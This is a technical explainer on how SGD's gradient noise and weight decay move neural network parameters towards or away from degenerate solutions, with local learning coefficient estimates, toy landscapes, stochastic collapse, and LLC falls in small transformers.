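SGD does not always end at the most degenerate solution it can reach, because the parameters can enter one degenerate layer and miss another. For example, with the loss x₁⁴(3 − x₁)⁶x₂², the line x₂ = 0 connects the line x₁ = 0, where the LLC is 1/4, to the line x₁ = 3, where it is 1/6. If the parameters start at x₁ = 1 on the connecting line, they have a 32% chance of reaching x₁ = 3 first, by Larsson's reasoning. Otherwise they enter the line x₁ = 0 and, in the limit, stay there, even though a path of zero loss leads to the more degenerate solutions at x₁ = 3.

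### What the theorem leaves open

Larsson proves that the Dirichlet forms converge, but not that the process does. He also leaves open whether the motions on separate layers join into a single process. His method does not in general cover noise that varies with position, and he singles out noise whose covariance equals the Hessian as particularly interesting. The theorem also doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because a ReLU is not analytic. Weight decay is easier to include, since it only adds a steady pull towards the origin along each layer.

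Another open problem is how the theorem, which concerns the training loss, relates to Watanabe's theory, which concerns the population loss. When targets are noisy, the set of parameters that minimise the training loss can be very different from the set that minimise the population loss.

For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by x₁²x₂, the correct output is always zero, and the targets contain noise of variance 1. The population loss is lowest on the two crossing lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. But with 10,000 training examples whose inputs have variance 1, the multiplier c that best fits the noisy targets is typically about 0.01 away from zero. The training loss is then lowest on the curve x₁²x₂ = c, which is smooth and has an LLC of 1/2 everywhere.

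The more degenerate solutions therefore no longer exist in the exact training loss. Their influence can be seen only at losses well above c² (about 0.0001).

### SGD on four small landscapes

In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer and Macé (2024) ran SGD on one- and two-parameter models that multiply their input by a polynomial Q(w). The inputs are standard Gaussian and the targets are pure noise of variance 1, so the best output is zero and the population loss is Q(w)², up to a constant and a scale factor. No parameter setting can fit the noisy targets exactly, so gradient noise can persist at the lowest loss, much as it does with label noise.

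| Loss | Less degenerate solutions | More degenerate solution | What SGD did |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | w = −w₀, LLC 1/2 | w = w₀, LLC 1/4 | Escaped to w₀ if the step size and w₀ were large enough |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | Line w₁ = 0, LLC 1/2 | Origin, LLC 1/3 | Zigzagged slowly towards the origin |
| (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴ | w = −w₀, LLC 1/4 | w = w₀, LLC 1/6 | Never escaped from −w₀ |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | Line w₁ = 0, LLC 1/4 | Origin, LLC 1/4, multiplicity 2 | Stuck on the line |

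The LLCs in the table follow the standard definition, which differs from the formula in the post. Corlouer and Macé write in one sentence of the post that the origin in the last landscape has a higher LLC than the line, but they evidently mean lower, since they call the origin more degenerate. By the standard definition, the two LLCs are equal and only the multiplicity differs.

With w₀ = 1.8, the loss reaches about 48 on the barrier between the sharp minimum and the degenerate one. Corlouer and Macé started 10,000 runs at random points between −1.8 and 1.8, with a step size of 0.01 and batches of 20. Within 500 steps, almost all the runs in the sharp basin had crossed to the degenerate one, and the fraction still in the sharp basin fell exponentially. Corlouer and Macé suggest that a rare batch moves the parameters far from the sharp minimum, where the slope is steep enough for a later step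 to carry them over the barrier.

Instability may explain most of this. If the loss is Q², the curvature at the sharp minimum is about 336, but gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 is stable only when the curvature is below 200. Even without noise, three steps from −1.9 lead to −0.61, almost the top of the barrier at −0.6. The curvature at the minimum reaches the stability limit when w₀ ≈ 1.58, and Corlouer and Macé report escapes for w₀ above about 1.6, where batch size has little effect.

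The post is inconsistent about whether the loss includes a factor of ½. If it does, the curvature would be 168, which is below the limit, so it is not certain that instability caused the escapes. Even so, the experiment is at best weak evidence that degeneracy caused them.

When both minima were degenerate, no run crossed from the one with LLC 1/4 to the more degenerate one with LLC 1/6, even with momentum. The runs were still more concentrated around the more degenerate minimum, but only because its wider basin contained more of the starting points.

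The two-parameter landscapes test whether SGD can move along a connected set of solutions with no barrier between them. When the loss rose quadratically around the line w₁ = 0, noise pushed the parameters off the line, and the slope there moved them towards the origin. The runs slowed near the origin and had not reached it after 5,000 steps. Corlouer and Macé conjecture that every run would end at the origin given unlimited time, in agreement with the Bayesian posterior.

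When the loss instead rose as the fourth power of distance from the line, the runs stopped near the line and their distance from the origin stayed constant. By Larsson's reasoning, equal noise would carry them to the origin, because the push along the line would be −1/w₂.

### Why degenerate directions hold SGD in place

We can derive the reason for the difference from the gradient on a single example. For input x and target y, half the squared error has gradient −∇Q · x(y − Qx). At a solution Q is zero, which leaves −∇Q · xy. Both x and y have variance 1 and are independent, so the average over a batch of B examples has covariance

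∇Q∇Qᵀ/B.

The Hessian of ½Q² is ∇Q∇Qᵀ + Q∇²Q, and the second term is zero at a solution. The covariance of the gradient noise is therefore the Hessian divided by B, so a direction with no curvature receives no noise.

For Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁, the slope of Q across the line w₁ = 0 is w₂², so noise pushes the parameters off the line everywhere except at the origin. For Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁², the slope is zero at every point of the line. Near the line, the noise shrinks in proportion to the distance from it, so the parameters stop moving along the line as they approach it.

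We can compare the two kinds of noise on Larsson's example, the loss ½Q² with Q = x₁²x₂, starting at (1, 0). Under either kind, x₂ fluctuates and x₁ moves towards zero.

- With equal noise of variance s² in every direction, the average push on x₁ per step is η²s²/x₁.
- With batch noise, the variance along x₂ is x₁⁴/B, which falls at the same rate as the curvature. The spread of x₂ then does not depend on x₁, and the average push is η²x₁³/B.

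With η = 0.01, B = 20 and s² = 1/20, the two pushes are equal at x₁ = 1. At x₁ = 0.1, batch noise gives a push 10,000 times weaker than equal noise does. Equal noise takes 200,000 steps on average to bring the parameters to the origin. After the same number of steps with batch noise, x₁ has only fallen to about 0.58, and reaching 0.1 takes about 10 million steps.

Equal noise therefore pulls the parameters harder as they approach the more degenerate line, while batch noise pulls them less. If the parameters start on that line, equal noise keeps them moving along it. With batch noise they stay where they started, because that noise is zero on the line.

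### How far the noise rule holds in real networks

The noise covariance is exactly proportional to the Hessian only in special models. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, point out that the two have different units, so the constant of proportionality can't be universal. Doubling the loss doubles the Hessian but quadruples the noise covariance. They derive a more general relation, in which the covariance is proportional to the average of the squared Hessians of individual examples.

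They find that the noise variance along a direction within a single fully connected layer grows roughly as the curvature to a power γ, where γ is close to 1 for squared error and between 1 and 2 for cross-entropy. If γ is 1.5, a direction with a hundredth of the curvature has a thousandth of the noise variance. Flat directions may therefore be even stickier in classifiers and language models than in Corlouer and Macé's examples, although the evidence covers only fully connected layers.

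A follow-up, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026), also supports modelling SGD's noise as varying with position. It separates the target into components that the network learns one after another. The noise along each component peaks before the network has fully learned that component, then decays to zero. A model with this changing noise matched real SGD better than one with equal noise, both during learning and in the distribution of final solutions.

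In the model studied by Corlouer and colleagues, SGD without label noise ends at the same solution as gradient descent without noise. With label noise, the strength of each component fluctuates around its final value, and the probability of a given strength falls roughly exponentially with the loss. They conclude that noise changes how long each component takes to learn but not the order in which the components are learned.

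However, their calculation assumes that the layers are balanced, so it cannot show movement along the zero-loss set. In the two-weight network from the previous section, balanced layers mean u² = v², which is where the drift from label noise ends. Their experiments relax this assumption and agree qualitatively with the theory, but they concern which components the network learns and when.

Neural networks normally have a non-convex loss and very degenerate noise. In *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?*, Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025) say that almost nothing is known about the equations that describe SGD's distribution under either condition, so general mathematics offers little help.

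### SGD as slow diffusion

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, take a broader view of the same stickiness. They treat late training as diffusion through a porous material whose pores are the low-loss regions. In ordinary diffusion, the distance R from the starting point grows as the square root of time. Their model has

R ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ)),

where λ is the LLC and d_s is the spectral dimension, which describes how quickly the process reaches new territory. The volume it has visited grows as t^(d_s/2). They argue that d_s cannot exceed λ in the long run, so R grows no faster than √t.

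If d_s is fixed, a lower λ in this formula means faster movement, so the formula alone does not imply that low-LLC regions are traps. The trapping follows from a separate result, that the time to leave a region is proportional to its low-loss volume for a given noise strength and exit size. At a loss tolerance of 0.0001, lowering the LLC from 2 to 1.5 multiplies this volume by about 100, ignoring constants, so a process that wanders evenly through the region takes longer to find an exit.

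The result assumes equal noise in all degenerate directions, an assumption that fails in Corlouer and Macé's examples. Hennick and De Baerdemacker start from noise proportional to the Hessian, but then replace the noise matrix with a single number. They justify this by showing that the difference between the two becomes small for small steps or large batches. But the noise itself shrinks at the same rate, so this does not show that it becomes equally strong in all directions.

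They measured how far several networks moved during late training. The language models continued training on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, and the image models were fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. The last two columns follow from their values of λ and d_s.

| Model | Estimated LLC (λ) | Spectral dimension (d_s) | Exponent d_s/(2λ) | Growth in distance over ten times as many steps |
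|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 | 2.2× |
| TinyLlama-15M | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.32 | 2.1× |
| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 | 3.1× |
| ResNet18 | 72.1 | 0.57 | 0.004 | 1.01× |
| ResNet34 | 73.5 | 0.62 | 0.004 | 1.01× |
| VGG16 | 159.7 | 0.14 | 0.0004 | 1.001× |

Ordinary diffusion would give a growth of 3.2 times. TinyStories-33M comes close to this, while the image models have almost stopped moving.

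A power law fits all six models well, with R² of at least 0.98. But Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d_s from the same measurements, by multiplying the slope of log R against log t by 2λ. Some value of d_s would match any exponent, so the good fit is evidence of slow movement but not of the LLC's role in it. Checking that d_s is below λ only confirms that the exponent is below 1/2.

Small networks trained on MNIST provide more direct evidence. With large batches and small steps, the average LLC correlated strongly with the total distance moved under SGD, but not under Adam. The LLC estimates came from single chains of 400 draws, much shorter than Lau and colleagues recommend, with no early samples discarded, so the correlation may partly reflect how the estimator behaves.

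### The comparison with Bayesian sampling

The paper's central claim is that SGD's local distribution is a tempered version of the Bayesian posterior, meaning that the posterior's probabilities are raised to a power and renormalised. The power depends on λ, d_s and a length scale ξ, which sets how coarsely the theory averages over the landscape.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested this on 512 points that form two interlocking crescents. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 64 units from 500 random starts, discarded the runs that had not converged, and used SGLD to approximate the posterior. They then grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often each method reached each cluster.

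After tempering, SGD's distribution almost matched SGLD's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them was 0.009, where zero means the distributions are identical. However, the exponent ξ = 0.5 was chosen after a comparison of how well different values fitted. An adjustable exponent makes agreement easier to obtain, especially if there are few clusters.

The two sets of samples were not independent either. Hennick and De Baerdemacker started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest LLC, so the test shows at most that the methods agree near solutions SGD has already found. It cannot establish whether SGD finds the most degenerate region. They accordingly limit their claim to plain SGD and to a local steady state, if one exists.

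SGD's solutions in this experiment concentrated at lower LLCs. This is consistent with SGD drifting towards degeneracy, but it would also happen if wider basins contained more of the starting points, as in Corlouer and Macé's landscape with two degenerate minima.

### Noise, connections and training time

The pair of 2 × 2 matrices from the first section shows how the type of noise can determine the outcome when a path exists. Training has reached W₂ = 0 with W₁ invertible, and the LLC would fall from 2 to 3/2 if W₁ dropped to rank one.

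With clean labels there is no gradient noise left, so SGD stays where it is however long it runs.

With label noise, W₂ fluctuates around zero and W₁ shrinks. If the noise in each output has variance σ² after averaging over a batch, each step multiplies W₁ by about 1 − η²σ². For η = 0.01 and σ² = 1/20, W₁ halves about every 140,000 steps. All its entries shrink in the same proportion, so W₁ stays invertible if it was invertible to begin with. The sharpness falls, but the LLC of the underlying solution remains 2.

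When noise is equal in every direction, the volume of low-loss settings of W₂ is proportional to 1/det(W₁)². This volume grows without limit as W₁ approaches rank one, just as the low-loss strip in Larsson's example widens towards the origin. By the same reasoning, W₁ loses rank in a finite time on average, and the LLC falls to 3/2.

Even when a path of zero loss connects two solutions, SGD reaches the more degenerate one only if the gradient noise persists after the network fits the data and pushes the parameters towards that solution. If no such path connects them, SGD also needs steps or noise large enough to cross the barrier between them.

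Training time matters even when these conditions hold, because the drift takes about 1/η² steps and batch noise can weaken as the parameters approach the degenerate solution. SGD may then get close to that solution without reaching it. An LLC estimate could still fall, because the estimator gives less weight to directions that have become very flat.

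## When does gradient noise shrink a network to a smaller one?

SGD can stop short of the most degenerate solution because its batch noise weakens as SGD approaches it. Weakening noise can also draw the parameters toward certain settings that correspond to a smaller network. Once SGD reaches these settings, no batch can move it away from them. Near them, the noise is proportional to the remaining distance, and if it is strong enough, it shrinks that distance to almost nothing. This can happen even where moving away would lower the loss, so the network may become simpler but fit the data worse.

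### Settings that SGD cannot leave

Suppose a hidden unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation function is zero at zero, as tanh is. The unit outputs zero, so the gradient for its outgoing weights is zero. Because those weights are zero, changing the unit's output would not affect the network's output, so the gradient for its incoming weights and bias is also zero. This is true for every example, so SGD can never move the unit's parameters away from zero.

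Two units in the same layer with the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights receive the same gradient at every step, so they stay identical throughout training. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "invariant set" for a set of parameter settings that SGD cannot leave once it enters. A network with one fewer unit could compute the same function when two units are identical, or when one unit's weights and bias are all zero. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 invariant sets of the first kind and 512 of the second.

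In *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, Ziyin (2023) traces these sets to mirror symmetries. Swapping two units leaves the network's output unchanged, and so does flipping the signs of all the weights of a tanh unit. Each operation is a reflection in parameter space, and the settings it leaves unchanged form the mirror. Only settings where the two units have identical weights, or where the tanh unit's weights are all zero, lie on these mirrors. The loss on any example is the same at equal distances on either side of a mirror, so at the mirror its slope in the perpendicular direction is zero.

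If the smaller network fits the data, a vanished unit makes the solution degenerate. For a unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight, the loss near w₁ = w₂ = 0 rises as w₁²w₂², as in the earlier example with an LLC of 1/2. If the smaller network does not fit the data, the point where the unit vanishes may be a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, or even a local maximum.

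### Why noise pulls the parameters in

Let s be the distance from an invariant set along one direction. The slope at s = 0 is zero for every batch, so close to the set the loss on a batch is about ½hs² plus a constant, where h is that batch's curvature. A step of size η then multiplies s by 1 − ηh, which is random because h varies from batch to batch.

Random multipliers shrink a quantity even when they average to 1. If each step multiplies the distance s by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, one step of each kind leaves s at 0.75 of its original value. After 100 steps, s is typically less than a millionth of its starting value.

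In continuous time the process is

ds = −a·s dt + b·s dB,

where a is the average curvature, b is the strength of the noise and dB is a random Gaussian increment with variance dt. To find the drift of log s, we use log(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2, where x is the relative change in s. On average x is −a dt and x² is b² dt, so log s drifts at a rate of

−a − b²/2.

Suppose a = −0.5, so that the invariant set lies on a local maximum and gradient descent without noise would move away from it. With b = 1.2, the drift is 0.5 − 0.72 = −0.22. After 20 units of time, a typical run is at about 1.2% of its starting distance, but the average distance over all runs has grown about 22,000-fold because a few runs go extremely far.

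Chen and colleagues prove that in one dimension an invariant set attracts the process if a + b²/2 is positive and does not if the sum is negative. The term b² is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. They also give a sufficient condition for many dimensions. Attraction here is local, meaning that a run that starts close enough to the set will probably stay close forever. The theorem does not show that a run from a random start gets close.

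The loss (s² − μ)²/4 has minima at ±√μ and a local maximum at zero. Once b² exceeds 2μ, every run ends up at the local maximum, wherever it starts.

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, analyse SGD in discrete steps. In one case of their example, the loss on each batch has curvature 1 or −2 with equal probability, so the average curvature is −0.5 and zero is a local maximum.

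| Step size | Multiplier if h = 1 | Multiplier if h = −2 | Effect of one step of each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | × 1.125 | SGD leaves the maximum |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.5 | × 0.625 | SGD converges to the maximum |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 4 | × −2 | SGD leaves the maximum |

SGD converges to the maximum for step sizes between 0.5 and about 1.28. The continuous formula puts the lower limit at 0.44 and gives no upper limit, so it is only a rough guide when steps are large. Ziyin and colleagues designed their examples as worst cases and don't claim they are typical of deep learning.

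### Weak signals collapse first

The curvature a depends on how useful the unit would be. If the unit could lower the training loss, a is negative, and the unit shrinks only if the noise is strong enough to outweigh this. If the rest of the network already fits the data, a is zero, and any noise that persists will shrink the unit.

For a single unit with one input, an activation function with slope 1 at zero, and label noise of variance σ², Chen and colleagues prove that the unit collapses if ησ²/2 exceeds the slope of the best straight line through the data. In the two-weight network from earlier sections, that slope is 1. With η = 0.01 and label noise of ±0.5, ησ²/2 is only 0.00125, so the unit does not collapse. The noise would need a standard deviation of about 14 to collapse it.

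Chen and colleagues then studied a two-layer linear "student" network with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, trained on 1,024 examples from a "teacher" of rank 8. Each training target contained a fixed error, and these errors added many weak, spurious components to the teacher's eight. A student overfits if it learns them. Under label noise, the student loses every component whose strength in the data is below ησ²/2.

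Lowering the step size lowers this threshold, and some of the lost components start to grow again. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and a tenfold cut in the step size reduces it to 0.02. By Chen and colleagues' formula, a component of strength 0.10 takes about 12.5 steps after the cut to undo each step of shrinkage before it, while one of strength 0.19 takes 0.6. Long training at a large step size therefore delays the recovery of the weakest components most.

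In the simulations, students trained with more label noise reached a lower test loss after 50,000 steps at a step size of 3 and 10,000 more at 0.3. The calculation assumes that the starting weights line up with the components of the data and that the noise acts on each component separately. The benefit also depends on the spurious components being weaker than the real ones, because the threshold removes weak components of both kinds.

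### Evidence from trained networks

Ziyin tested the effect of noise without weight decay in two linear models. The first was a regression with 200 inputs, trained on one example at a time for 100,000 steps. Larger step sizes produced sparser solutions when each coefficient was written as a product of two weights, which gives the model mirror symmetries. The ordinary version did not become sparse at any step size.

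The second model was a product of two 200 × 200 matrices, and its rank fell as the gradient noise grew stronger. Adding the identity to each matrix removes the rotation symmetry between them, and with this change the model always kept full rank. These comparisons are good evidence that noise and symmetry together can shrink a model.

Chen and colleagues trained two deep image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth alternative, because ReLU's scaling symmetry could create larger invariant sets that are harder to identify. They counted a unit as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were both below 10% of the largest norm in its layer, and two units as identical if their weights differed by less than 10% of their norms.

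Several layers contained large groups of nearly identical units. When the units were sorted by incoming weights alone, their outgoing weights fell into the same groups, as an invariant set requires. In VGG-16, the fraction of distinct units dropped sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the width doubles from 256 to 512 channels. In a talk on this work, *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, Ganguli (2023) adds that the earlier layers did not collapse.

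In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps at a step size of 0.1. The researchers cut the step size to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps, with eight runs for each. The longer a network had trained before the cut, the fewer distinct units it had at that point and the higher its final test accuracy. The networks therefore became simpler, as measured by distinct units, while the loss was level.

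It is less clear that gradient noise was the cause, because all of these deep networks also trained with weight decay of 0.0005, which favours the same invariant sets. If two units have weights of 3 and 1, the sum of squares is 10, and moving both to 2 lowers it to 8. Ziyin proves that, for any setting off a mirror, strong enough weight decay makes the setting's projection onto the mirror the better solution. When he trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, blocks of units with matching activity appeared with weight decay of 0.001 but were very rare without it, although both runs had batch noise.

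Chen and colleagues found that larger step sizes generally left fewer distinct units, but a larger step size also strengthens weight decay at each step, and a longer run applies weight decay for more steps. Their label-noise experiment is a better test because it kept the step size, weight decay and number of steps fixed. More label noise again left fewer distinct units. However, random labels also weaken the signal in the data, so weight decay can more easily outweigh it.

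The theory predicts that smaller batches should act like larger steps, but the number of distinct units did not vary with batch size in any simple way. Chen and colleagues suggest that sampling without replacement and random alterations to the training images may be responsible. On present evidence, noise probably contributes to the collapse of image classifiers, but weight decay may be the main cause.

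### One-way jumps in rank

Weight decay and noise can also combine to lower a network's rank. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, study linear networks with three or more layers that fill in the missing entries of a matrix. With weight decay, the loss has local minima of different ranks. Gradient descent can get stuck at a minimum whose rank is higher than needed to fit the data, but SGD can jump to one of lower rank and cannot jump back.

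Jumps go only one way because of the network's depth. Suppose a component has strength w in each of L layers, so its strength in their product is w^L. The data can push w up with a force proportional to w^(L−1), while weight decay pulls it down with a force proportional to w. With three layers, halving w quarters the push but only halves the pull, so below some size the component always decays. With two layers, both forces are proportional to w, so a useful component can grow back from any size.

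A jump starts when an unusual run of batches draws all its entries from the same r columns. If the run lasts long enough, weight decay erases the other columns and the rank falls to at most r. Wang and Jacot prove that for small enough weight decay and step size, SGD eventually enters the region around the minima of rank r or less, for any r of at least 1, and never leaves it. Jumps can still happen when the network is able to fit the data exactly, because weight decay keeps the fit slightly off and so preserves some gradient noise.

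Wang and Jacot say that the average wait for a jump can be absurdly large. They demonstrated a jump on a 2 × 2 matrix with a missing entry, using a three-layer network of width 100, weight decay of 0.1 and a step size of 0.2. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the proof guarantees only about a one in 10¹⁵ chance of a jump in any 50 steps. The network jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps, so jumps must also arise in likelier ways. Among copies of the network that continued training with gentler settings, those made after the jump filled in the missing entry correctly and those made before it did not.

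Deeper networks jumped more easily. On a harder version of the problem, all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps and none of the five three-layer networks did. The proof also assumes that SGD draws each entry independently, whereas standard training uses every example once per pass through the data. Under standard training, an unusual run of batches would have to fit within a single pass.

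### When the network loses capacity it needs

The one-way theorem doesn't depend on how much rank the data require. Given unlimited time, SGD would reach rank one even if the true matrix had rank five, so Wang and Jacot recommend training for long enough "but not too long".

Lost capacity also matters when the task changes. Ziyin trained a linear model on ten regression tasks in a row, starting each task from the final weights of the previous one. The number of dead parameters rose steadily from task to task when each coefficient was written as a product of two weights, but not in the ordinary model. Adding weak Gaussian noise to the gradients fixed the problem, because this noise does not vanish on the invariant set and can push the parameters off it. Adding a small fixed random number to every weight also worked, because it removes the symmetry. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity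 and Improve Optimization* (2024) develops a general method of this second type.

Dead ReLU units also stay dead during training, even if their weights are large. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025) proves that they keep receiving zero gradient, in an analysis of why SGD and Adam can fail to reach the lowest possible error.

Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, prove for a broad class of training rules, including SGD and Adam, that distinct units can merge only when the step size exceeds a critical value. Merging makes the network less expressive. The result is consistent with collapse at smaller steps, because the distance between two units can keep shrinking without reaching zero. In principle, a later change in the data or the step size can separate such units again.

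### Adam and transformers

The argument for collapse does not carry over directly to Adam. As a unit's weights approach zero, their gradients shrink in proportion, but so does the recent gradient size that Adam divides by, so the steps stay about the same size, at least until the gradients are as small as the constant that Adam adds to prevent division by zero. For two nearly identical units, however, the difference between their steps still shrinks with the distance between them. Their shared gradient can stay large while the difference between their gradients shrinks, so Adam rescales both gradients by nearly the same amount.

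*Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) uses this shared rescaling to extend the theory to Adam and to AdamW, the version of Adam with separate weight decay. It assumes that gradient noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, and that large gradients are clipped. Its theorems hold only under a trapping condition, which the paper measures on a trained transformer.

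Ziyin trained attention-only transformers with one or two layers to infer a linear rule from examples in the input. The key and query matrices, which determine the attention weights, lost rank together, and lost more with stronger weight decay. This does not test whether gradient noise causes collapse, because he used Adam on the full training set, so there was no batch noise. Weight decay is the likelier cause.

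## Does measured complexity fall during real training runs?

Noise and weight decay can make a network simpler, but a network that starts from small random weights must first become more complex to fit its data. This rise is better documented than any fall. Hoogland and colleagues also found periods of training when the estimated LLC fell in two small transformers, but both were still learning when the fall began.

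### Complexity rises as networks learn

Deep linear networks show most clearly why complexity rises in steps. If both layers of a two-layer linear network start with the same small weight u₀ for a target component of strength s, that weight u grows at the rate u(s − u²). This is close to su while u is small, so growth is exponential at first. The component reaches half its final strength after a time of about log(s/u₀²)/(2s). With u₀ = 0.001, a component of strength 4 takes 1.9 units of time and one of strength 1 takes 6.9. For much of the time in between, the network computes roughly a rank-one function and the loss is almost level.

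Each plateau lies near a saddle of the loss, so researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle learning. If we treat the network's current function as its target, the LLC rises with each new component. For two 100 × 100 matrices, Aoyagi's formula gives a lowest LLC of 3,750 at rank 0, 3,775 at rank 1 and 3,799.5 at rank 2.

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) cites Yedi Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), who use saddle-to-saddle learning to explain a bias towards simplicity across network architectures. In 2023, Abbe and colleagues showed that SGD also learns functions of increasing complexity in one class of nonlinear models, under restrictions on the input data.

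Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, followed the LLC in a nonlinear network small enough for exact calculation. The network is trained to compress six inputs into two numbers and then reconstruct the inputs. Only one input is nonzero at a time. The output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W has one column per input, and each column can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. At many of the points where the loss has zero slope, some of the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon and the rest have little or no effect.

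| Arrangement | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth input ignored | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, with a positive bias for the sixth input | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

These LLCs follow from counting parameters, because each LLC here is half the number of independent directions that change the loss. The network has 12 weights and 6 biases, which makes 18 parameters. Rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 directions remain at the hexagon and the LLC is 8.5. At the plain pentagon, the ignored input's two weights and bias can also vary without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7.

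Chen and colleagues trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples, with batches of 20 and a step size of 0.005. They started many of the runs near a high-loss square arrangement so that the runs would pass through several plateaus. In every transition they list, the loss falls and the estimated LLC rises. Some of the most degenerate arrangements had negative estimates, so only the order of the estimates is informative.

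When Chen and colleagues sampled from the Bayesian posterior instead, the most common arrangement changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. The free energy formula had predicted a change at about 600. In both SGD and Bayesian learning, then, the network moved to more complex arrangements with lower loss. But no SGD run went from the pentagon to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a transition may be possible but very unlikely at any one step.

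### Two transformers in which the estimated LLC falls

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of two transformers. One was a language model with 3.4 million parameters, trained to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in the Pile, a large collection of text. Its only hidden layers were two attention layers, which draw information from earlier tokens. Each layer had eight attention heads working in parallel. The model trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens, using AdamW with a constant learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.05.

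The other transformer had 51,717 parameters and learned to do linear regression from examples. Each training sequence had its own hidden rule, a random vector t of four numbers. It contained eight pairs of an input x and an output t·x plus random noise of variance 0.125. To predict each output, the model had to work out the rule from the earlier pairs. It trained for 500,000 steps with Adam, without weight decay, and every batch contained 256 new sequences.

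Hoogland and colleagues then divided each run into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve. They smoothed the curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the number of steps, and placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero or nearly zero. The boundaries depend on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints, and how close to zero the slope must be. Once these choices are fixed, the division is automatic and uses no information about what the model has learned.

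| Model | Steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts each token from the one before it |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Uses token positions and learns common short sequences |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | **LLC falls**; heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Learns to continue patterns seen earlier in the text |
| Language | 17,000–50,000 | No major change found |
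| Regression | 0–1,000 | Predicts roughly zero whatever the context |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the context |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | **LLC falls**; many normalisation weights go to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | **LLC falls**; the collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| Regression | 320,000–500,000 | No major change found |

The stages match changes in behaviour that Hoogland and colleagues measured separately. At the end of the language model's first stage, for example, its predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible predictions based on the current token alone.

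They also trained each model from five random starts. The first four language stages appeared in every run, including the one in which measured complexity fell, although the last stage split into more parts in three of the five. All five regression stages appeared in every run, with little variation. The falls are therefore unlikely to be due to one particular starting point, but all five runs of each model used the same design and training settings.

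### The fall in the language model

The language model's LLC fell for only 2,000 steps, or 4% of the run. During this time, two heads in the first layer began to attend more to the previous token. After the fall, two heads in the second layer learned to attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Together, the four heads form an induction circuit. For instance, when an unusual surname appears a second time in a text, the circuit helps the model complete it.

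This drop came well before the model had finished learning, so the model cannot have been drifting along a set of finished solutions. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the drop may reflect interactions between attention heads, but they did not trace its cause.

They found a similar fall in a one-layer language model, between steps 400 and 900, and did not investigate that one closely either. In both models, the fall came before a noticeable bump in the loss. A one-layer model cannot form this two-layer circuit, so the circuit cannot explain such falls in general.

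Weight decay could have contributed, but it acts slowly at these settings. Apart from the gradient update, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − 0.001 × 0.05, so a weight with no effect on the loss would shrink by about 10% over the 2,000 steps. Weight decay is therefore unlikely to have removed large unused weights within the stage, although it had already been acting on them for 6,500 steps.

### The fall in the regression model

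The regression model's LLC fell for 280,000 steps, more than half the run. By then the model could infer rules from context, and its performance on typical sequences continued to improve. It got worse on unusually large inputs, mainly when their variance was more than about three times the training value, but it continued to improve on rules with unusually large coefficients.

The clearest structural change was in the normalisation layers, which rescale the model's internal activations and then multiply each of their 64 components by a learned weight. In the last normalisation layer, most weights went to zero, so the model's prediction depended on only a few components. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC, because changes to many other parameters then have little effect on the output.

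The LLC can be lower when a component has no effect on the next layer. Suppose a component has normalisation weight g and feeds the next layer through p weights, v₁ to v_p, so that only the products gv₁ to gv_p affect the output. If the products must take particular nonzero values, they impose p constraints and contribute p/2 to the LLC. If they must all be zero, setting g to zero is enough, and they contribute 1/2.

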